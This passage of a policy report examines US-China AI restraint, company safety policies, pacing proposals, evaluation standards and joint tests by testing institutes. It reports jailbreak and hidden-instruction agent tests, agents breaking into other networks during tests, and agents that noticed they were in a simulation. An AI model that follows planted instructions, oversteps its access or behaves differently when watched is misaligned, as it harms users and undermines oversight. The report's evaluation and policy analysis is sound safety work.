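The clearest statements of restraint on AI by the United States and China concern human control. Biden and Xi's statement in November 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi apparently extended it to other military decisions in November 2026. Although the two countries made these political commitments jointly, each has to carry them out alone, without inspections.

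In the 2024 statement, China and the United States were probably promising only to continue what they already did, since there is no public evidence that either government wanted to let a computer decide on a nuclear strike. Officers and officials can cite the statement if anyone later proposes letting a computer make that decision. But it is little evidence of whether either country would accept a limit on something it wanted to do.

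The 2026 understanding is broader and much less clear. In the interview that AsiaOne reports, Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. These are different rules. Many warships have guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule might prohibit these guns, while the second would almost certainly allow them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it.

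Outsiders can read published doctrine to check whether it requires a human decision, and they can ask how officers train for it. In Bidgood and Revill's study, Christopher Park proposes that states share this kind of information about biological weapons, reasoning that an army can't use a weapon well without rehearsing. Observers at an exercise could see whether a drone breaks off its attack when it loses its radio link. If it carries on, no human is controlling it at that moment, though a human may have chosen the target earlier.

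Foreign observers would not see the most important facts. An officer may have only ten seconds to make the final decision, and may have learned to approve whatever the system recommends. To detect this, an observer would need to see the command software and the records of real decisions, which no army would show a rival. Software can also change overnight. For nuclear weapons, the two governments could at least compare their written rules, including whether an AI system may assess a warning of attack before a human sees it.

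### What companies have held back

Companies began their own version of unilateral restraint in 2023 by publishing safety thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind the following May. The later two policies look like reciprocation, but governments were also pressing companies to set thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do so.

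A company sets its own threshold, usually decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change the policy later. Because of competition, two companies have weakened unconditional promises and moved towards ones that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that stopping alone would not help if others went ahead. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that it was no longer enough for companies to publish their safety practices, and that governments needed to do more.

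Companies have also withheld models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared misuse. Two graduate students reproduced the full model that August, and OpenAI released its own in November. The delay gave researchers a few months to study the risks. In 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model and kept it private, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. No rival could have responded to Anthropic's restraint, because Anthropic had not announced it.

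In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems first. This was probably the most useful of the three decisions, because it had a specific purpose that a short delay could achieve even if rivals soon built something similar.

But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code and run experiments that help build a stronger successor. If the model had hidden faults, they might do the most damage in this internal work.

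### A wait before the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit on this internal use. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. One would require a developer with a much stronger new model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which automated AI research needs little human involvement. Amodei's other principles cover risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff.

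Amodei wants this to be a law that binds all frontier developers. Suppose instead that Anthropic alone adopted a 75-day wait. Its researchers could keep using the previous model, and the company could sell the new one if it was safe to release. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 75 days with the old model would achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so the wait would set its research back by 25 days.

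If the new model tripled the speed of research, the same wait would set research back by 50 days. If it made research ten times as fast, the setback would be more than 67 days. The setback therefore grows as models contribute more to research, which is also when an undetected fault would be most dangerous. The table uses the lower figure of 25 days.

| Strategy | What Anthropic would do | Progress lost if nobody follows |
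|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Announce waits for its next three models and invite rivals to take any comparable step | 75 days |
| Tit-for-tat | Wait once, publish the evidence, and wait again only if rivals do | 25 days |
| Conditional reciprocity | Offer to wait if OpenAI and Google wait too, under the same rules | None |

GRIT would give the company time to show that it was serious, and rivals could respond in ways that suited them, for instance by admitting outside evaluators. But investors might not tolerate three waits in a row. Tit-for-tat would limit the loss, but rivals can't see which model a company's researchers are using. Without good evidence, they would make the kind of mistakes that cause cycles of retaliation. Embedded evaluators could help if they published the dates when internal use began.

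Conditional reciprocity is the safest option for Anthropic and the hardest to arrange. The companies would have to agree on what "much stronger" means and on how to treat a rival that joins late. American competition law may also be a problem, because an agreement between competitors to delay their work can look like a cartel. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. So far they have only declared support, which is much easier than delaying their work.

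A national law would solve some of these problems. If the United States adopted the wait alone, no American company would lose ground to another, and the government could punish any company that cheated. Chinese officials could read the law and would know that Congress could not quietly repeal it. They would still need evidence that companies obeyed, and evidence from American evaluators might not convince them. The United States could add demonstrative verification by letting foreign engineers inspect some of the records.

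Congress could also write a condition into the law, as it did with nuclear tests in 1992. The wait might apply for two years and then lapse unless China had adopted a similar rule. This would give Beijing a reason to respond and limit the American loss if it did not. But if the Chinese government expected to catch up during those two years, it might prefer to do nothing, so the length of the wait would matter.

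### Handing the lead to the less careful

The usual objection to one-sided restraint is that careful developers who slow down will be overtaken by careless ones. Anthropic has used this argument to justify its own existence. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to others. In his September essay, Amodei argues for a slower pace but also warns that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. These positions are compatible only if the slowdown is short enough, or shared widely enough, that careful developers aren't overtaken.

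Karpf is suspicious for a different reason. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf asks whether its chief executive, Amodei, should help set everyone's pace. Reagan had a similar suspicion of Gorbachev in 1985. A company that is ahead could benefit from a law that slows everyone down. It would have much less to gain from slowing down alone, so a voluntary wait would be better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than another essay.

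The historical cases are only a partial answer to the objection. Nixon, Bush and the Biden administration gave up things that mattered little to their security, so a rival that didn't do the same gained little. The Soviet Union built a huge biological arsenal after 1969 without gaining a usable advantage over the United States. When restraint sacrifices so little security, it makes sense even if the less careful side never responds.

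Restraint that involves little sacrifice may not impress a rival. Gorbachev's pause failed partly because Reagan thought the Soviet Union was giving up little. Bush avoided this problem in 1991 by giving up weapons that he no longer needed but that still worried Moscow. The best step is therefore one that requires little sacrifice from the initiator but matters to the rival. In AI, a government could keep models out of its nuclear command system and let the other side question its officers about the rules. A company that found a dangerous flaw in its own model could warn competitors whose models might share it.

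Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated, but a developer that stops improving its most capable models for a long time has no comparable protection against a rival that continues. A developer with a 30-day lead would still be ahead after a wait that set it back 25 days, but not after one that set it back 50. The objection that rivals will overtake is therefore weak against the first few waits and becomes stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

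This is a reason to try a wait early. A leading company could try one with the next model that speeds up its research only modestly, publish the start and end dates, and let embedded evaluators confirm them. Its staff could record what they found during the wait and how much progress they lost. If 75 days of testing found nothing that 20 days would have missed, the company could shorten the next wait. If the testing found a serious fault, rivals would have their own reason to adopt a wait.

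## Technical standards and testing bodies

A company that uses a waiting period to test its new model may want to share the results with rivals, but they can interpret the results only if they know how the company measured them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a hacking test every time it tries. One laboratory gives it one attempt at each task and reports a score of about 10%. Another gives it ten attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports about 65%, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. Both scores are correct, but an official who saw only the scores would think the second laboratory had a far more dangerous model.

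A technical standard can prevent this confusion. It is a written specification that others can adopt for how to build, measure, test or report something. For the hacking test, it might set the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how successes are counted. A law could require developers to run the test and punish those who refuse. A company policy could set the score at which the company would delay a release, and the company could change that score a month later. A norm is a shared expectation, for instance that responsible developers test before release. People can hold it without agreeing on what counts as a test.

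A testing standard does not by itself require anyone to run the test, and it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. This makes it weak, but also easier to agree on when relations are poor, because rivals who reject each other's limits may still want to measure models the same way.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Large buyers can require suppliers to meet a standard. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, should help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them, so that public bodies would know which ones to hire.

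Insurers can also press companies to meet safety standards. American nuclear plant operators jointly own a company that provides much of their property insurance, and it covers only members of the industry's own safety institute. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI developer that did not protect its models to an agreed standard.

A judge deciding whether an AI developor had been careless could use a published standard as evidence of which precautions were reasonable, even if the developer had never adopted it. After two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey in 1928, the owner of the tugs argued that few tugs carried radios that could receive weather warnings, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable.

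Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that gets its own method into such a standard makes it harder for other members to shut out its products.

The most direct route is for legislators to refer to standards in a law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. The European Union goes further by giving companies that follow an approved standard a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume they meet the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether the finished standard reflects the AI Act and, if so, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may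 comply in another way if they can prove it is good enough, but most prefer to follow the standard.

### Nuclear safeguards before the Non-Proliferation Treaty

According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the IAEA began work in 1957 with a mandate to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. No global treaty yet obliged countries to accept its inspectors, but the agency wrote inspection rules anyway. The first set, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. In 1965, a broader set tied the number of inspections to the amount of nuclear material at a site. A small reactor might get one routine visit a year, while inspectors could enter the largest at any time. The agency extended these rules to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

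States accepted the rules because they wanted reactors and fuel, and suppliers made inspection a condition of the sale. The Soviet Union was hostile to the system at first but began to support it around 1963. The United States opened several of its own civilian reactors to the agency, which gave inspectors somewhere to practise.

When diplomats completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, they could require states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from an agency that already had rules and inspectors. But those rules covered only the reactors and materials that a state had submitted, and the treaty needed to cover all the nuclear material in a country, so governments had to negotiate a new model agreement. They finished it in 1971. The earlier work saved them some effort and taught them how inspections went in practice.

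Inspection rules also came too late for some nuclear equipment. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, but without international inspection. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion. For AI, this suggests writing rules before the chips are sold and expecting to revise them. Countries that want advanced chips or access to large data centres might accept inspection to get them, as countries once did to get reactors, though a country that makes its own chips would have less reason to.

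### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that revealed dangerous features of its design. The Soviet authorities kept the details from staff at other plants with the same type of reactor, including Chernobyl, where one exploded in April 1986. In May 1989, operators from both blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They modelled it on the institute that American operators had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

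WANO's members are the organisations that run the plants, so no legislature had to approve its creation. Its main tool is peer review, in which experienced staff from other plants, usually from several countries, spend two or three weeks at a site. They read the plant's procedures and also watch operators at work, then report privately to its managers. Members began these reviews in the early 1990s, and within two decades nearly every commercial nuclear station had received one.

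It is hard to say how many accidents this prevented, because governments were also paying for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors and regulators were becoming stricter. The reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could withstand a tsunami like the one that flooded the Fukushima plant in 2011. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, was a member at the time. Members afterwards agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

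The nuclear operators cooperated because another Chernobyl would have threatened all of them. A serious accident might give AI companies a similar reason to cooperate, and they too could start without a treaty. But they compete far more directly than power stations in Ukraine and Ohio, which could not take each other's customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn something worth billions of dollars. Confidential reports let plant managers speak more freely, but they cannot reassure a rival government that never sees them.

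### Encryption and the hidden back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its secret keys. One method of generating them, called Dual EC, used two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could keep a secret number that related them, use it to predict the rest of the output from a small sample, and so read other people's encrypted messages.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted Dual EC in the committees that write such standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST, the American standards institute, did so in 2006. Some experts objected that the method was slow and strange, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that it could contain a back door. But it stayed in the standards until after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks indicated that the NSA had planted one. In 2015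 the network equipment company Juniper found that somebody had altered its version of Dual EC, apparently to use the back door themselves.

In 1997 NIST, the US standards agency, invited anyone in the world to propose a new cipher, and received 15 serious candidates from 12 countries. Cryptographers spent a little over two years publicly trying to break one another's designs, and found successful attacks on five of them. NIST then chose a Belgian entry, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. Banks, phone makers and governments use it worldwide, including in countries that distrust the United States.

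States can also distort standards for commercial gain. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption method. Foreign firms could get the details of the method only by working with selected Chinese companies. China suspended the requirement the next year under American pressure.

Trust therefore depended less on which country ran the process than on whether outsiders could examine every part of the result. Trust was also slow to recover. In 2018 ISO's experts declined to add two NSA ciphers to one of their standards, partly because of Dual EC. A shared AI test could be rigged in similar ways, for example with a set of tasks that leaves out the strengths of one country's models. Its designers should have to explain every choice that looks arbitrary and let the other side try to cheat the test before anyone adopts it.

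### Candidates for AI standards

Bucknall and colleagues found that protocols are among the safest subjects for rivals to work on together. Four kinds of protocol look most useful for addressing the dangers in this report.

| Subject | What a standard would specify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tasks, tools, number of attempts, how to draw out the model's best performance, and scoring | The details can help somebody build the capability |
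| Reports of incidents and evaluations | What to record, how quickly to report it, and how to mark uncertainty | Companies fear liability and embarrassment |
| Security of model weights | Which attackers a developer must be able to keep out, and how to check | A detailed description of the defences helps a thief |
| Terms | Shared meanings for words such as "agent", "incident" and "loss of control" | Each side may prefer a definition that leaves out its own conduct |

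The second row is the most urgent because the US-China incident channel has no published reporting form, and American companies may soon need one for domestic reports. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For the third row, the RAND Corporation proposed five levels of security in 2024, to protect against attackers ranging from a lone amateur to the most capable states. A standard could turn each level into a list of measures that an auditor could check. Hardware attestation would also need common formats, so that a monitor could read attestations from different manufacturers' chips.

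### ISO, Europe and China

The United States and China both take part in the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee published a standard on AI terminology in 2022 and guidance on risk management in early 2023. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, followed in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company that adopts it must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The standard doesn't prohibit any specific model capability.

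The European standards have more legal force and have taken longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. It lets them skip the final formal vote on a draft if national members approve it in the consultation, and leave the comments for the next edition. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of the first major standard, EN 18286, to 12 July 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

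EN 18286, another management standard, describes a quality management system mainly for companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The AI Act uses that term for AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. A separate standard on managing risk was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, lists 35 AI standards still under development. The delay matters less than it might have, because the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

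Developers of general-purpose models can follow a separate code of practice, which requires evaluations of the most capable models to be valid and reproducible. The code covers dangers closer to those a treaty would address, but it leaves most of the evaluation method to the developer.

China has gone furthest in linking standards to permission to operate. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing, supported by technical standards that experts from companies, universities and government write together. Under one set of requirements, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and later developed into a national standard, providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 answers acceptable. The standard is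 formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because regulators use such tests when deciding whether to register a service.

Most of those questions concern what a chatbot says, including about politics, so a high score reveals little about whether the model could help make a virus. Sheehan reports that regulators have since moved on to labels for AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, more recently, agents. Still, the Chinese system shows that a government can make its companies test their models before release, and keep changing the tests, without greatly slowing the companies down.

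### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes that test AI models know more about dangerous capabilities than most standards committees. In November 2024 they formed an international network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits a narrower purpose, which CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes as strengthening measurement methods.

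Its members have published three joint tests.

| Date | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | A pilot on general knowledge, invented facts and several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore for the language tests | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages, with a separate test of hacking ability |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private information and hacking |

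The United States did not take part in the third joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for later joint tests that found none.

For the second test, the institutes translated nearly 700 English prompts into up to nine other languages and used them to test two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

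In their third test, the institutes evaluated agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks involving fraud or private information. Some asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. Averaged across the languages, one model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. These scores are much lower than those in the earlier test, though the models and tasks were different.

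In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on the same sets of puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The test computers had faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. A laboratory that didn't check for these faults might have wrongly concluded that a model was harmless.

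Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools in every exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but no record shows that it ran a model in any of the tests. Canada, a much richer country, doesn't appear to have run one either, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain this. It is unclear from the reports whether either country wanted a larger role. A government that only translates the questions still has to trust whoever runs the test, and China would be unlikely to trust the US or UK to do so.

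Even the UK institute, one of the strongest, has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on others for access. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies not to give it new models until US agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If a close ally can lose access this easily, a shared standard should also let an institute repeat a test on a model that anyone can download.

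### Certifying the paperwork

A company may meet a management standard by keeping good documents while its product remains dangerous. In the best-known example, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certification body TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

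An AI company's certificate can mislead even when there is no fraud. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, and in 2026 it disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' networks during tests. The certificate wasn't false, because the standard doesn't require a company to prove that an agent cannot escape, but a minister would have been wrong to take it as a sign that the tests were safe.

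Defenders of management standards can reply that records matter most when something goes wrong. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could search old logs for the breach, and a company without them might never have found it. A management standard can make such logs routine and put a named person in charge of reading them. That is a good reason to require a standard, but it doesn't justify relying on one alone. After the implant scandal, the EU introduced unannounced audits and more product checks. AI auditors could similarly test a model chosen at random, or watch staff handle a simulated escape, as WANO's teams watch operators at work.

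### Tests that go out of date

In Europe, more than three years passed between the Commission's request for standards and the first reference to one in the Official Journal. Tests of frontier AI can become useless much faster. The institutes' third exercise used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles that were difficult for the models of July 2025. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of the puzzles it was given when allowed repeated attempts. Researchers call such a test saturated because it can no longer show which of two strong models is more capable.

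A model may also have seen the questions during training. The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to check for both problems and to consider keeping questions private. But the document, which the members finished in July 2026, lags behind the technology. It mainly covers tests in which software marks a model's answers. It leaves out methods specific to agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These omitted areas cover most of the incidents that worried governments this year. The members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

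One remedy is to standardise the parts of an evaluation that change slowly. Evaluators will still need to record the number of attempts and keep transcripts after the puzzles are obsolete, so the standard could set out the procedure while a technical group replaces the puzzles every few months. The IAEA revised its rules repeatedly in the 1960s, although reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do. Procedures can also become outdated, since the 5 million tokens that made little difference in 2025 might matter a great deal to an agent that can work productively for days.

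Skipping the formal vote in Europe speeds up the work, but some objections then have to wait for the next edition. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A complainant had also questioned whether the committee included a wide enough range of experts, according to another European Ombudsman document. Dual EC is a reason to take these concerns seriously, because the committees went ahead with it after experts had raised doubts.

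### When nobody agrees what to measure

The strongest objection to AI safety standards is that there may be nothing to standardise yet. A committee can specify how to measure the length of a bolt because everyone knows what length is, but evaluators have no comparable agreement about what makes an agent safe.

In the third joint test, for example, a single score mixed up a model's safety with its competence. A model passed a harmful task by refusing it and an innocent one by completing it safely. If it tried an innocent task and failed because it could not use the tools, that also counted against its safety. The Canadian team concluded that the models seemed safer in Farsi than in English on some tasks only because they were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

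Scoring was uncertain too. The testers used two other AI models as judges and compared their judgements with those of human assessors. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The report gives the same model's English pass rate as 57% in one appendix and 60% in another. With 158 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight points in either direction. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so they may have behaved differently than they would in real use.

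A bad measurement can do more harm once it becomes official. NAAIMES warns that automatic marking encourages evaluators to measure whatever software can easily score. If a law then required a minimum score, companies would train their models to reach it. Sheehan suggests that the United States should share a technique if it would make a rival's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either percentage with much confidence.

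People usually learn to measure something by trying it together and comparing their failures, as seismologists did for decades before the test-ban treaty. The institutes made some progress this way in a few months. They used one automated judge in the second test and two in the third, and the French team then recommended a separate score for each type of task. By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight principles, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report enough for others to repeat the work. The members still disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and had not settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

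This evidence supports a standard for reports now, but only provisional standards for tests. Two laboratories can both record how many attempts they allowed, which tools the model had and how often human assessors overruled the automated judge, even if they disagree about what the score means. A provisional test could expire after six months unless the experts renewed it, and nobody could cite an expired test. Provisional tests should have no pass mark until evaluators can show that models with better scores cause less harm in use.

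## Whether interim work prepares for binding agreements or replaces them

Interim measures such as provisional tests and blank incident forms are useful now, and many people who favour them also hope they will make a binding agreement easier to reach later. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) propose steps that governments could take immediately to improve the odds of later limits on military AI. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the "Pacing the Frontier" letter for asking for groundwork without demanding an immediate slowdown. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Washington think tank Center for American Progress advises other countries, companies and civil society to continue the discussion if the U.S. and Chinese governments won't engage, so that it is ready when conditions for negotiation improve.

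Critics fear the opposite effect. Interim measures might make governments and voters feel safe enough to stop asking for an agreement at all.

### Five premises

The argument for preparing during a deadlock needs all of these to be at least roughly true:

1. Deadlocks end, sometimes suddenly.
2. Governments then choose from what is ready.
3. Preparation takes longer than the opening lasts.
4. Interim work does not make an agreement less likely.
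5. For AI, the opening comes before serious harm.

An opening is a period when the main rivals are willing to make binding agreements. Nuclear history provides some evidence on the first four premises but little on the last.

### Do deadlocks end?

Several deadlocks in arms control ended quickly. The one over nuclear testing broke in 1963, less than a year after a crisis, and another that began in 1979 ended in 1987. Sokov describes a slower case, the talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe. They began in the 1970s and made no progress until the mid-1980s, when the parties negotiated a new mandate and left their old disputes behind. They signed a treaty in 1990. Sokov also notes that negotiations speed up once the hardest part is over, because the wish to finish overcomes caution. The end of a deadlock can therefore look more sudden than it was.

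But people remember these deadlocks partly because they ended. Diplomats began working on a complete test ban in 1958 and finished a treaty in 1996, but it still hasn't taken effect. Of the agreements stuck in legislatures in the late 1990s, the Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002, but START II never did. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) write that the superpowers took more than twenty years to begin managing their nuclear competition cooperatively, and needed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to get there. They must be counting to the arms limits of the early 1970s, since the hotline and the first test ban came sooner.

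Sokov suggests the present deadlock may last because Russia and the West each seem to think they can win soon, whereas Cold War leaders expected decades of conflict and so wanted to make it safer. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI within a few years would have the same reason to put off an agreement.

### Do governments choose from what is ready?

The best example of interim work preparing for a binding agreement is the IAEA's voluntary guidelines, published in January 1985, on how states should report radioactive releases that cross borders. Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification that drew on those guidelines. The test ban treaties of 1963 and 1996 also fit this pattern. In 1963 governments banned only the tests they could already monitor, and in 1996 they adopted the Group of Scientific Experts'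 design for seismic monitoring.

Governments sometimes act before the preparatory work is done. In 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev acted within days to withdraw nuclear weapons, without a treaty text or inspection method. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, the existing inspection rules were not good enough for it, and governments took until 1971 to write new ones. Preparation seems to affect what governments agree to more than whether they agree.

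An agreement drafted in advance can also become obsolete. Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### A readiness calculation

An invented example shows why preparation time matters. Suppose the methods an agreement needs take five years to prepare, each year there is a 15% chance that an opening for an agreement begins, and each opening lasts two years.

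Work that starts now will finish at the end of the fifth year, too late for any opening that begins in the first three years, because that opening will have closed. The chance that no opening begins in those three years is 0.85³, or about 61%. Work that starts only when an opening begins will finish three years after the opening closes.

The table shows how this changes under other assumptions. Where the danger has a date, the work must be ready during the first opening and before that date.

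| Preparation | Danger arrives | Start now | Start when an opening begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | No date | 61% | 0% |
| 1 year | No date | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | In 3 years | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | In 3 years | 39% | 28% |
| 5 years | In 10 years | 42% | 0% |

If preparation takes only a year and nothing else is urgent, governments can safely wait. Starting now doesn't help if preparation takes five years and the danger arrives in three, so a faster method would be needed. These figures give the chance of being ready, not of reaching an agreement. They also leave out later opportunities to reach an agreement and the time needed to negotiate one.

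Five years is a reasonable guess for how long some of the work would take. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take longer than that to become widespread, according to the estimate Ansari cites, while an incident form might take a few months. Openings for agreements also vary in length, and the one that began around 1985 lasted about a decade, long enough to start some projects from nothing. Early preparation is therefore most valuable for hardware, chip records and tested instruments, and less valuable for documents that experts could draft quickly.

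### Can interim work make agreement less likely?

Some evidence suggests that interim work can replace binding agreements. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved nuclear tests underground, the public worried less about fallout, and pressure for a complete ban weakened. In 1988 a former Pentagon official described colleagues who welcomed work on a new measuring technique because it would delay a ban. No treaty has ever covered the short-range weapons that the US and Soviet presidents withdrew informally in 1991. None of these cases proves that a full agreement was otherwise available, but the 1988 case shows that some officials have used preparation to stall.

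In other cases, modest measures led to stronger ones. The weak rules of 1975 on military exercises preceded the Stockholm rules of 1986 and then the treaty of 1990. Kühn and Williams hope that informal limits on military behaviour can similarly serve as a bridge until formal arms control becomes possible again, provided the limits aren't merely symbolic. But they also cite research suggesting that powerful states like informal arrangements because these restrict them less. Such states might therefore be happy to keep the informal limits instead of moving on to formal arms control.

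Psychology research doesn't settle the question. People who agree to a small request are sometimes more willing to agree to a larger one, but a 1983 review of the experiments by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that the effect was weak and inconsistent. The experiments also tested individuals rather than governments.

The readiness calculation shows that this risk is worth taking when preparation is slow. Suppose the danger arrives in ten years and interim work halves the yearly chance of an opening, from 15% to 7.5%. If preparation takes five years, the chance of being ready in time falls from 42% to 33%, but waiting would give no chance at all. If preparation takes one year, waiting gives a 77% chance and interim work reduces it to 54%. It therefore makes sense to build something slow, such as a chip register, even if doing so weakens the demand for an agreement. A voluntary pledge that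 a government could have written quickly is harder to justify.

### Will the opening come before serious harm?

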